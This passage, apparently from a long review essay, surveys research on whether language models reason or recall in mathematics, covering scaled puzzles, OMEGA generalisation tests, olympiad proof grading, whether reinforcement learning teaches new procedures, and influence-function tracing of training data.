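To estimate how common this was, Huang and colleagues read 20 of each model's failures on hard versions of problems it had solved in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's failures and 25% of Claude's to memorised methods or assumptions. Since o1-mini failed on 21.5% of the hard versions, a rate of 40% would mean that memorised methods caused it to fail on at most about 9% of them. The other failures had ordinary causes, such as missed cases and algebra mistakes, which are to be expected on harder problems. These are rough figures from small samples, but they suggest that most of the drop was not due to misplaced heuristics.

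The researchers also found that showing a model the original problem and its solution first could hurt its performance, because it sometimes followed the example without adjusting for what had changed.

People make this kind of mistake too. For *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942), the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out water with three jars. If the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, you can get 100 by filling the largest and pouring off 21 once and 3 twice. After several problems that needed this method, people were given jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and had to get 20. The same method still works, but 23 − 3 is much quicker, and most people missed it. With jars of 28, 76 and 3 units and a target of 25, the practised method fails but 28 − 3 works, and many of them got stuck.

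A fair human baseline for the edited problems would come from people who had practised on the originals. Huang and colleagues report results for 18 models but no people, so it is unclear whether a well-drilled student would show a smaller drop than o1-mini's 16 points.

### Puzzles of growing size

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, is the best-known test that raises difficulty while keeping the rule fixed. They gave reasoning models four puzzles that can be scaled to any size, and reported that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain size.

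One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of discs. To move *n* discs, you move the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, move the largest disc to the target peg, and move the *n* − 1 discs on top of it. This takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen.

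A model can know this rule and still be unable to write out every move. If each move takes ten tokens, the solution for fifteen discs is about 328,000 tokens long, but o3-mini could handle only 200,000 at once. In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Lawsen argued that such limits explained part of the collapse. He also pointed out that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, because the puzzle's rules make it impossible for six or more pairs of people to cross in a boat that holds three. A score of zero on those puzzles therefore doesn't measure the model's ability.

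Arkoudas and Batzoglou object more broadly that failure on very large puzzles reveals little about reasoning. The solution to the Tower of Hanoi repeats a fixed pattern, so writing out a long one mainly tests bookkeeping and the capacity to produce a lot of text, and failure at that size is unsurprising.

### Training on one level and testing on another

OMEGA avoids both flaws described in Lawsen's reply. A program generates each problem together with its answer, so every problem has a solution, and Sun and colleagues checked that a sample of the largest ones fit comfortably within the models' limits. They used 40 templates from six areas of mathematics, with several levels of difficulty.

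They first tested four leading models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy was near 100% at the easiest level and fell towards zero as the level rose. In one family of problems, the models count the ways to distribute letters among boxes. An easy problem might have seven letters and three boxes, while a typical level 6 problem has fourteen letters of five kinds and five boxes with room for 2, 2, 2, 3 and 5 letters.

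The models solved none of the level 6 problems, even with 32 attempts at each. The length of the answer was not the obstacle. Sun and colleagues wrote a short program for these problems and counted its steps. The level 6 example took 1,059 steps, or about 21,000 tokens if each step takes 20, and the models could handle at least 128,000 tokens.

Sun and colleagues conclude that more attempts can't make up for a basic limitation. But occasional slips could also produce a score of zero, as they could on a long research project. The table shows the chance of completing the program's average number of steps at each level without a mistake. For level 6, it uses the number of steps in the example instead.

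| Level | Steps | 99% of steps correct | 99.9% of steps correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 2 | 65 | 52% | 94% |
| 3 | 180 | 16% | 84% |
| 4 | 444 | 1.2% | 64% |
| 5 | 702 | 0.09% | 50% |
| 6 | 1,059 | 0.002% | 35% |

Even 32 attempts at level 6 would hardly help a solver that gets 99% of its steps right but never catches its mistakes. The fall in accuracy therefore can't show whether the models lacked a procedure or made mistakes in carrying one out.

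The models' written reasoning provides better evidence. Sun and colleagues looked at DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers to problems about the rank of a matrix, which is a grid of numbers. The rank is the number of rows left after removing, one at a time, each row that is a sum of multiples of the others. Gaussian elimination, a standard procedure, finds the rank of a matrix of any size. On the easiest level, about 65% of the model's text was calculation. By level 7 the share had fallen below 40%, and guesses about the answer had taken up much of the space. The remaining calculations were more accurate than those on the easier levels.

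DeepSeek-R1 seems to have abandoned the procedure when it became tedious. If its only problem were occasional slips, it would have kept calculating and made more mistakes in total. The evidence comes from one model and one type of problem, and another model, o4-mini, did the labelling. But it suggests that a model can have a general procedure and still guess.

Caution could also cause errors. In about 38% of its wrong answers on the easiest level, DeepSeek-R1 had reached the right answer and then replaced it with a wrong one.

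Nobody outside the companies knows exactly what leading models were trained on, so Sun and colleagues also trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They used reinforcement learning on about 1,000 problems at a time, all from levels 1 and 2, then tested the model on problems that differed from the training problems in one of three ways.

The exploratory tests use the same type of problem at a higher level, such as larger letter problems.

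The compositional tests combine two skills that the model has practised separately. For example, a model that has practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and finding the roots of a polynomial might be asked for the greatest common divisor of x^5 + x^3 − x^2 − 1 and x^4 − 3x^2 − 4. These factorise as (x^2 + 1)(x^3 − 1) and (x^2 + 1)(x^2 − 4), so the answer is x^2 + 1.

The transformative tests require a different approach to a familiar type of problem. After practising Gaussian elimination on small matrices, the model has to find the rank of an *n* × *n* matrix with a 1 wherever the row and column numbers sum to an even number and a 0 elsewhere. The model can't carry out the elimination step by step for an unspecified *n*, but the rows alternate between 1, 0, 1, 0, … and 0, 1, 0, 1, …, so the rank is 2 for any *n* greater than 1.

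The table gives some of the changes in accuracy after training, in percentage points.

| Test | Practised problems | New problems |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: logic puzzles | +61 | +53 |
| Exploratory: geometry | +31 | +8 |
| Compositional: rotating polygons and matching letter patterns | nearly +70 and +16 | +15 |
| Transformative: matrix rank | +56 | −30 |

On logic puzzles, most of the improvement carried over to the next level, which is hard to explain if the model had only memorised small cases. On other problems, very little did. Euclid's method finds greatest common divisors for numbers of any size, but training on levels 1 and 2 of this problem raised accuracy on level 3 only from 6% to 10%. Training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy on level 5 unchanged at 3%. On the letter problems, the trained model solved none at level 3.

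In most of the compositional tests, accuracy rose by 6 points or less, and it did not rise at all on problems combining greatest common divisors with polynomial roots. The largest gain, from 5% to 20%, came on problems such as counting the rectangles inside a twelve-sided figure, after training on rotating polygons and matching letter patterns. When Sun and colleagues trained the model on linear equations and greatest common divisors instead, its score on the same test fell to 2%. The gain therefore depended on training in the relevant skills, and the model did learn to combine them to some extent.

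On the transformative tests, accuracy often stayed at or near zero. The one notable gain was 10 points on geometry problems, where the model used its old methods on variants simple enough for them to work. The untrained model had done well only on matrix rank, scoring 70%, and training reduced this to about 40%. Practice on one method seems to have made the model less likely to use another it already had.

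These results are less clear-cut than they look. Each compositional and transformative test had only 20 to 50 problems, so the 30-point drop represents between 6 and 15 of them. Whether a problem needs a new approach is also partly a matter of judgement. In one transformative problem, you count the paths across a 10 × 10 grid when a wall blocks all but one cell of a column. The intended insight is that every path must pass through the gap, which leaves ten paths. But you can also get the same answer in at most 100 steps with a routine method, writing in each cell the number of ways to reach it.

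The main limitation is that the experiment covers only short, narrow training of small models. A second Qwen model of the same size, specialised in mathematics, gave similar results. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that more varied training data could fix many of the individual failures, but suspect this would hide a deeper weakness.

### Right answers without proofs

All the tests described so far check only the final answer, which a model can also reach by guessing. Human graders can catch this. For *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025), Mahdavi, Daliri and colleagues had seven former olympiad medallists and researchers grade five models' solutions to 455 problems proposed for the International Mathematical Olympiad between 2009 and 2023. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, solved 3.8% of them completely.

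Some of the problems require a final answer as well as a proof. On these, DeepSeek-R1 gave the right answer 63% of the time, but none of those solutions was fully correct. OpenAI's o3-mini gave the right answer 48% of the time, and about one in seven of those answers came with a valid solution.

One example is the problem of finding all functions f on the real numbers such that f(x² − y²) = x f(x) − y f(y). The model's solution only checks that f(x) = kx works. This answer is correct, but the solution doesn't show that no other functions work. The missing proof starts by setting y = 0, which gives f(x²) = x f(x). The original equation then becomes f(x² − y²) = f(x²) − f(y²), which implies that f(a + b) = f(a) + f(b) for all a and b. Calculating f((x + 1)²) in two ways and comparing the results gives f(x) = x f(1), so there are no other solutions.

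The models more often generalised from a few examples or settled for trial and error when a problem had a final answer, and more often invented facts or left claims unjustified when there was only a statement to prove. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that the invented facts result from reinforcement learning that checks only final answers.

Symmetry is a common heuristic behind such guesses. If a problem treats two quantities alike, the best solution often makes them equal, but not always. If *x* and *y* are non-negative and add up to 2, *xy* is largest when both are 1, but x² + y² is largest when one is 2 and the other is 0. A separate team (Sun, Min and colleagues, 2026) found in *Challenging the Boundaries of Reasoning* that o3-mini had assumed two sides of a figure were equal without proving it. On another problem, a model made a similar assumption and answered 3081 instead of the correct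 2625.

The same team tested three small models that write proofs in Lean, which doesn't accept an unproved assumption of this kind. With 32 attempts per problem, the models solved between 9% and 14% of 150 new olympiad-level problems, compared with 76% to 85% of an older, widely available set. The new problems may simply be harder, so the gap isn't clear evidence of memorisation. Many failures also had little to do with mathematics: 62% of one model's attempts contained no usable code, mainly because it had run out of space.

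Performance on proofs changed quickly. Mahdavi and colleagues published their results in April 2025, and by July two companies had systems that wrote five complete proofs at that year's olympiad. *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) describes the Open Proof Corpus, a collection of more than 5,000 proofs by language models. Human graders accepted 43% of these proofs. The problems came from a range of contests, many of them easier than the olympiad, so this figure doesn't measure progress since April.

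The models also got better at judging proofs. In an earlier test by Mahdavi and colleagues, models shown a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem picked the correct one between 46% and 57% of the time, which is close to chance. On the Open Proof Corpus, which contains different proofs, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 85.4% correctly, against 90.4% for people. This is one of the few direct comparisons with people in these studies. Models were much worse at finding errors in their own proofs.

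Arkoudas and Batzoglou's results suggest that the gap between how well models find answers and how well they write proofs depends heavily on the model. The table compares three models' scores on MATH 500, which asks only for final answers, with their scores on one of the simpler proof-writing tasks in the paper's bare logical notation.

| Model | Final answers | Proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.6% | 35% |
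| DeepSeek 3.1 | 91.5% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% | 94% |

The three models score almost equally on final answers, but GPT-4.1 scores 53 points lower on proofs than on final answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro scores slightly higher. The tasks differ in content as well as form, so the difference between the two scores is only a rough measure. Still, the result doesn't fit the view that language models in general can only guess answers.

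Arkoudas and Batzoglou also used a proof checker that ignores small slips in notation and finds the first real error. They found that the leading models often had a good plan for the proof but made mistakes carrying it out. Models also wrote invalid steps that they correctly rejected when the same steps appeared alone. In such cases the model could recognise the error but did not use that ability while writing the proof.

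### A number missing from training

None of these tests requires a concept that is absent from the training data. Mathematicians faced that kind of difficulty with the prime number theorem, whose first proofs needed complex analysis. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) created a small version of it by training networks on 10,000 sums, such as 2 − 1 + 4 + 5 = 10, that never used zero as a number. The symbol 0 appeared only as the last digit of answers like 10, much as Babylonian scribes used a mark for an empty place long before Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628.

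The test consisted of sums such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. The networks learned to solve new sums without zero but failed on those involving zero, however long they trained. It made no difference whether they had first learned English from a large body of text, including a version from which the researchers had removed all arithmetic. Two larger models, with about a billion weights each, also failed.

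A few examples were enough to change this. When 64 of the 10,000 training sums contained zero, a network that had first learned English got more than 60% of the test sums right. With 1,024, it got more than 90%. Networks that had not learned English needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy.

Zeng and colleagues then left out each of the other digits in turn. The networks performed best without a digit from the middle of the range, such as 4 or 5, and worst without 0 or 9. This may be because a network can infer a missing digit's meaning from the digits on both sides of it, while 0 and 9 have a neighbour on only one side. In the base 8 experiments, the networks again performed worst without the digits at the ends, 0 and 7.

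The networks were tiny by current standards and had to answer without a chain of thought. Zeng and colleagues plan to test larger models and say that written reasoning might help. The task was also demanding, because nothing in the training sums showed that the 0 in 10 could stand alone as a number. A person who knew only these sums might see that 3 − 3 needs an answer and propose one, but the study did not test people.

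## Does reinforcement learning teach new procedures or select among old ones?

Zeng and colleagues' networks learned to use zero only after they saw examples of it. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards supplies no worked examples, because the model learns from its own successful attempts. Researchers therefore disagree about whether this training can teach a model new procedures or only helps it choose better among methods it already learned from text.

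### How the training works

Training starts from a base model, which here means the model before reinforcement learning. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, say eight. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. GRPO, a widely used version of the method, then scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

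If two of the eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct attempts more probable and that of the wrong ones less probable.

If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the average, so all the scores are zero and the problem has no effect on the weights. If the model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will include a success less than 1% of the time. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) cites a proof by Davis and Recht that methods of this kind can't make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

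But a model's chance of solving a problem can change during training. The model uses the same weights for every problem, so training on easy problems can make it more likely to solve a hard one. Once some attempts at the hard problem succeed, training can reinforce them. Researchers disagree about how far this can go.

### Measuring what a model can reach

Researchers usually measure a model's reach with pass@k. To estimate this chance of at least one success in *k* attempts, they collect *n* attempts, where *n* is at least *k*, and count the correct ones, *c*. They then calculate the chance that *k* attempts drawn at random from these *n* include a correct one. There are C(n, k) ways to draw *k* attempts, and C(n − c, k) of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is

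pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimate is unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value. The simpler formula 1 − (1 − c/n)^k is too low on average.

Suppose a test has two problems, A and B, and each model makes ten attempts at both. The base model solves A three times and B once. The trained model solves A nine times and B never. At *k* = 5, the estimate for the base model is 1 − 21/252, or 92%, on A and 1 − 126/252, or 50%, on B, for an average of 71%.

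| *k* | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 45% |
| 2 | 37% | 50% |
| 5 | 71% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model pulls ahead at *k* = 3 because it still occasionally solves B.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossing in real models. They compared Llama 3.1 8B and several Qwen2.5 models (7 to 32 billion weights) to versions of the same models that had undergone reinforcement learning. The six mathematics tests ranged from school word problems to the AIME, and *k* went up to 128 or 1,024, depending on the test. The reinforcement-trained versions were ahead at *k* = 1, but the base models overtook them when *k* reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva test, the base model with 32 billion weights was about 9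 points ahead at *k* = 128. Programming tests and problems with images gave similar results.

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-weight base model solved 23 at least once. The version trained with reinforcement learning solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes a model find correct solutions more often, but only solutions that the base model could already produce. By contrast, a model trained to imitate solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved many more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Imitation can therefore add methods that the base model lacked.

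### What the crossings can and can't show

At large *k*, a model may get credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right answer about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues removed 12 of the 30 problems because the model could sometimes guess the answer without written reasoning, and the curves still crossed. They also read the reasoning behind rare successes. Of the 25 school word problems that the base model solved less than 5% of the time, 24 had at least one valid solution. On the AIME, five out of six did, not counting one unclear case.

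Such checks are difficult. One of the two AIME solutions printed in the paper as examples of the base model's correct reasoning contains two errors that cancel out. In the problem, 900 residents all own a bag of sweets, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a spade. Exactly 437 own two of these things and 234 own three. The problem asks how many own all four. The model's final equation is right, but the model adds the four totals to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculates 437 + 2 × 234 as 805 instead of 905. Both figures are 100 too low, so their difference is still the correct 1,119, and the model reaches the correct answer, 73. The programming results are harder to dismiss, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck.

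Another objection is that the training was too short or too narrow. Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, practised problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

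In the first 150 steps, the model improved equally on practised and new problems and lost almost nothing at *k* = 256. After that, it improved mainly on the practised problems and solved fewer of the new ones at *k* = 256. At 128 problems per step, it had gone through the whole collection almost 29 times by the end. Some of this loss may therefore come from practising too few problems too often, rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

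The distinction between finding solutions more often and finding new ones also matters less for long problems. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will complete a 30-step proof about once in a billion attempts. If training raises the success rate per step to 99%, it will complete the proof 74% of the time. Training can therefore make a practically impossible proof likely without teaching the model any new steps. Yue and colleagues' tests couldn't show this effect, because the base model could solve most of the problems within a few hundred attempts.

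### A family the base model never solved

Yue and colleagues left open whether longer training would change the result. Mingjie Liu, Shizhe Diao and others tested prolonged training in *ProRL* (2025). In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), Sun, Cao and colleagues cite *ProRL* as evidence that reinforcement learning can extend a model's abilities on tasks where the base model does poorly, specifically two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. They add that such evidence often comes from large, mixed collections of problems, which makes it hard to isolate how a model found a new strategy.

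For a cleaner test, they adapted Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. A factory can only remove a colour from the front of a tape, which determines the robot's next stop, or add a colour to the end. The researchers invented a text notation for factories and wrote new puzzles, so no model could have seen them in training. In one family of puzzles, the factory must accept every tape that contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

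The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test puzzles in this family in 128 attempts each. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because there was no success to reinforce. The researchers therefore began with partial credit, rewarding each factory for the share of test tapes it sorted correctly. This soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally produced a fully correct factory, though less than 1% of the time. They then rewarded only fully correct factories. The success rate barely changed for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

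The held-out puzzles came from the same family as the 742 training puzzles, so the result shows that the model learned to solve that family, not that it could solve others. It is still strong evidence that training is not limited to solutions the base model can find in 128 attempts. But the partial credit gave the model more information than a pass or fail would have. The underlying idea may not have been new to the model either, since recognising a pattern by tracking how much of it has appeared so far is a standard computer science exercise. The model may mainly have lacked a way to express that idea in the game's notation.

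Even with partial credit, the model never produced a perfect factory on a harder Manufactoria family. Practice on other families could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to the target family. Puzzles about repeating colour patterns prepared the model for the pattern family, but equally difficult puzzles that treated the tape as a binary number did not.

The researchers tested transfer more directly with programs that simulate bouncing balls. They trained the model on six basic families of problems, such as those with a rotating or moving container, then tested it on harder versions, combinations and cases that needed a different approach. It solved 50% to 75% of slightly harder problems but less than 10% of the hardest. On some combinations it had never practised, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. The rate stayed near zero on problems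 that required recognising special starting conditions that make the ball's path repeat perfectly.

Combining skills worked much better than in OMEGA, where Sun and colleagues found that practising two mathematical skills separately rarely helped a small model use them together. The later paper, which shares several authors with OMEGA, suggests that programs are easier to combine because a model can merge pieces of code without inventing a new line of reasoning.

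### Learning to compose functions

A research problem may need only a new combination of known techniques. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine what it knows. They used 25 operations on strings of letters, each with a meaningless name such as "func_16". One operation removes repeated neighbouring letters, and another repeats a string. Applied in that order, they turn "aabbc" into "abc" and then into "abcabc".

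Llama 3.1 8B first learned each operation separately, from worked solutions with the definitions removed. It then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final strings. The researchers divided the operations into two sets, used combinations from one set for training, and tested the model on combinations from the other.

Reinforcement learning on single operations raised accuracy on new single operations to about 90%, but accuracy on pairs of operations stayed below 25%, and accuracy on longer combinations was close to zero. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model solved 64% of new pairs, almost 30% of triples and about 15% of combinations of four. When it was instead trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same kind of pairs, it solved only 15% of pairs and at most 2.6% of triples.

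The model had therefore learned something that applied to operations it had never combined and to longer chains than any in training, which is closer to a general procedure than to a stored rule about particular pairs. But the procedure was not fully reliable. If the model got 64% of pairs right because it did each operation correctly 80% of the time, it should have got about 51% of chains of three and 41% of chains of four right. Its actual scores were much lower, although the strings also get longer and harder to handle with each added operation.

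Yuan and colleagues also suggest that the curves cross because tests mix easy and hard problems, which can hide gains on the hard ones. On single operations and pairs, which the base model could often solve given enough attempts, the trained model's lead shrank as *k* grew, as Yue and colleagues had found. On harder combinations the lead widened, from 4 points at *k* = 1 to about 25 at *k* = 1,024 for chains of five operations. The survey on reward modelling describes a similar current consensus, that training sharpens what a model can already do but may produce new behaviour on problems just beyond its reach.

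The skill even carried over to a different task, Countdown, in which you combine given numbers to reach a target. With 95, 14 and 18, for example, you can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown by imitation solved 17% of three-number problems. Adding the reinforcement learning on strings raised this to 35%, but the model solved only about 6% of four-number problems. A model trained on the string combinations but not the basics of Countdown failed completely.

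The base model's mistakes suggest that reinforcement learning may partly have restored an ability the imitation stage had suppressed, that of combining operations. In more than half of its failures on triples, the base model ignored the combination, for instance by analysing only one of the operations. Llama's original training text must have contained plenty of code in which one function acts on the result of another, but the imitation stage then trained it on thousands of single operations.

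Yuan and colleagues think OMEGA's model failed to combine skills because its training never rewarded combining them. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports the view that practising separate skills may not be enough, and reports that practising combined tasks also improves the separate skills. However, the bouncing-ball model combined skills it had practised only separately, so combined practice isn't always necessary.

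### Choosing between two methods

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, controlled which methods a model had before reinforcement learning. The task was arithmetic modulo 11, with the numbers replaced by arbitrary symbols. In some problems, the model had to find the result from a starting number and a list of steps. In others, it was given the result instead and had to find the starting number.

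Suppose you are working modulo 11, and you add 3 to an unknown number, then add 1, and get 3. To work backward, you undo each step, so 3 − 1 = 2 and 2 − 3 = −1, which is 10 modulo 11. To work forward, you have to carry the unknown through every step and solve an equation at the end. Working backward is easier for problems like this, but if you know the starting number, it is easier to work forward.

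In one experiment, copies of a small Qwen model learned to solve problems with two to five steps by working forward, backward, or either way at random. All three versions got about 80% right. Reinforcement learning then trained them on problems with six to nine steps. The mixed version quickly rose to at least 95% on both types of problem, because it learned which method suited which problem. The forward version stalled at about 60% overall and the backward version at about 50%.

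Neither version discovered the method it had not been taught, although undoing steps one at a time is ordinary school algebra that was surely in the base model's training data. Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods emerge, and conclude that reinforcement learning mostly selects among existing methods and, to a lesser extent, makes them more reliable on longer problems. The result comes from one small model and no more than 1,000 training steps, so larger models or longer training might give different results.

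Much of the disagreement is about what counts as new. Krishnamurthy and colleagues count longer chains of known steps as an improvement to an old method, while Yuan and colleagues call the ability to build such chains a new skill. How well a model combines steps can depend on the form of the problem. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found that a model trained on Countdown could handle more numbers and expressions with new shapes. It learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c + d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable on those nested to the right, such as a − (b − (c − d)). A fully general procedure for combining operations should handle both shapes.

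### An open recipe for olympiad gold

These experiments isolate single effects in artificial tasks. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model called SU-01 to write olympiad proofs and reports scores after each stage. The starting model had about 30 billion weights and had already been trained with reinforcement learning for physics olympiads.

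They first trained it to imitate 338,000 texts, most of them written by DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a larger model. The texts included solutions, checks of those solutions for errors, and corrected versions. Many of the problems came from olympiad websites, forums and training books.

Reinforcement learning then took only 200 steps. The first 96 used 8,967 problems with checkable answers. In the other 104, a separate model judged whether the whole solution was valid, so the researchers could add 16,287 problems, most of which required proofs. They also gave the model being trained some of its failed solutions to repair, and saved its rare successes on hard problems to train it on again.

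For the hardest problems, they added repeated search. The model writes a solution, then revises it and looks for errors until a solution passes the model's own checks five times in a row. It does this for up to 30 rounds in each of ten separate runs.

| Stage | Final answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2% | 33.8% | 6.2% |
| After imitation | 59.8% | 57.6% | 14.8% |
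| After rewards for answers | 77.2% | 76.7% | 25.2% |
| After rewards for proofs | 77.5% | 77.1% | 38.1% |
| With repeated search | not reported | 91.0% | 49.5% |

No single stage accounts for most of the progress on advanced proofs. Imitation added about 9 points, the two stages of reinforcement learning added 10 and 13, and search added 11. The stage that rewarded correct answers improved the proofs even though it did not check the reasoning.

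On the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, SU-01 scored 21 points out of 42 without search and 35 with it, the minimum for gold. On the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 15 without search and 35 with it, matching the best score among 340 human contestants. An automatic system graded the solutions produced without search, while human experts graded those produced with it, so the grading may explain part of the difference. The American result is better evidence because the 2025 problems were public before DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale came out.

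Search did not change the model's weights, so SU-01 could already produce every part of the proofs it found by searching. It also had to identify a good proof without an answer key, which pass@k does not require. In many solutions, SU-01 put the problem into a standard form and then calculated. For example, it used complex numbers for a geometry problem on the American contest, where people would usually look for the right extra lines and angles.

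Li and colleagues did not repeat the training with a smaller or different collection of problems, so we can't tell how much of the result comes from covering the right ones. They removed problems that overlapped with the tests, but others from the same pattern families presumably remained. We also can't tell whether reinforcement learning supplied any new methods. Before search, SU-01 scored about the same on basic proofs as the model it had imitated and 4 points higher on advanced ones, so most of its techniques could have come from those 338,000 texts.

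Even with search, SU-01 got no points on two of the twelve problems. One was the 2025 tiling problem that Google's and OpenAI's systems had also failed to solve. SU-01's argument rearranged the columns of the grid invalidly. Ten runs are too few to tell whether it could not produce the necessary idea or would have produced it in a thousand runs.

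## Can recall be separated from reasoning by tracing training data or editing weights?

The direct way to find out what SU-01 learned from its 338,000 training texts would be to remove some, retrain it and see which proofs it could no longer write. Testing each text separately would take 338,000 training runs. Researchers have looked for ways to separate what a model recalls from what it works out that need less computation. They estimate how much each training document contributed to an answer, remove parts of the weights to see which abilities suffer, or check whether a model can recite the test problems.

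### Estimating what a document contributed

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if you removed one document from its training data, without training it again. For example, a model with a single weight, trained to minimise the average squared distance from the numbers 2, 4 and 9, sets the weight to their mean, 5. The number 9 is 4 above the mean and makes up a third of the data, so the influence function estimates that removing it would lower the weight by 4/3, to about 3.7. Retraining on 2 and 4 would actually lower it to 3. The estimated change is in the right direction but too small, because a third of the data is a lot to remove. With millions of numbers, the estimate would be almost exact.

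For a language model, the influence of a document *x* on an answer is

I(x) = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(x).

Here *f* is the log-probability of the answer, and L(x) is the loss on the document, which measures how badly the model predicts it. Counting the document more heavily in training would move the model's weights in the direction −H⁻¹∇L(x), and the product with ∇f measures how much that move raises the answer's log-probability. *H* describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction, so multiplying by its inverse shrinks the document's effect in directions where moving the weights would quickly worsen predictions on the rest of the training data.

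Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied this to two models from Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Ranking all the training documents for one question takes about as much computation as the original training, so they used a sample of 5 million documents. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the world's tallest mountain, and 40 reasoning questions. The reasoning questions involved doing arithmetic such as (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, and solving linear equations.

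The researchers then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question to see whether they contained the answer.

| Model | Answer found, factual questions | Answer found, reasoning questions |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion weights | 30% | 0% |

The sample did contain answers to individual steps for at least 13 of the 20 sums, but in documents that ranked lower.

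Documents that showed a method ranked high. For the slope questions, documents with the formula (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁), in mathematical notation or as code, were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger one. A document that mattered for one slope question also tended to matter for the others, whereas most factual questions relied on separate documents. Control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share documents in this way, so similar wording doesn't explain the overlap.

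Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answered these questions by applying procedures learned from many documents rather than by retrieving stored answers. The main weakness is that the study examined only a sample of the training data, which could easily omit a document that appeared only once. The models might therefore have relied on rare documents that nobody checked. The researchers acknowledge this but think it unlikely for such simple calculations, especially since the highly ranked documents were clearly relevant.

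Even if they are right, the result doesn't show whether the model learned a heuristic or an algorithm. A model that has read the slope formula many times might only store the rule to subtract and divide whenever a question gives two points and asks for a slope. Or it might learn what a slope is and work out the formula when it needs it. Either way, it would depend on the same documents and get all 20 questions right. The difference would appear on a question that never mentions a slope, such as one that gives the water level in a tank at two times and asks how fast the tank is filling.

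In arithmetic, a model develops a set of rules about ranges and last digits from thousands of sums other than the one it is solving, and it could learn column addition from them too. Influence scores show which texts shaped an answer, but not how the model stored what it learned from them.

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025) applied the method to problems closer to olympiad level in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion weights to imitate about 17,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, then estimated which of these contributed most to correct answers on tests that included the AIME. Hard problems contributed more than easy ones. Passages in which a solution tried another approach after reaching the right answer also helped. When they changed the training mix to favour hard mathematics and easy programming tasks, accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose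 from 10% to 20%, a gain of about three problems out of 30.

Kou and colleagues traced only this last stage of training, so their rankings would leave out any technique the model had picked up from its original training text. *Influence Functions for Efficient Data Selection in Reasoning* (Humane, Cudrano and colleagues, 2025) uses influence scores to choose training solutions for mathematics. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) aims to make the method workable on larger models.

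### Removing weights that few texts use

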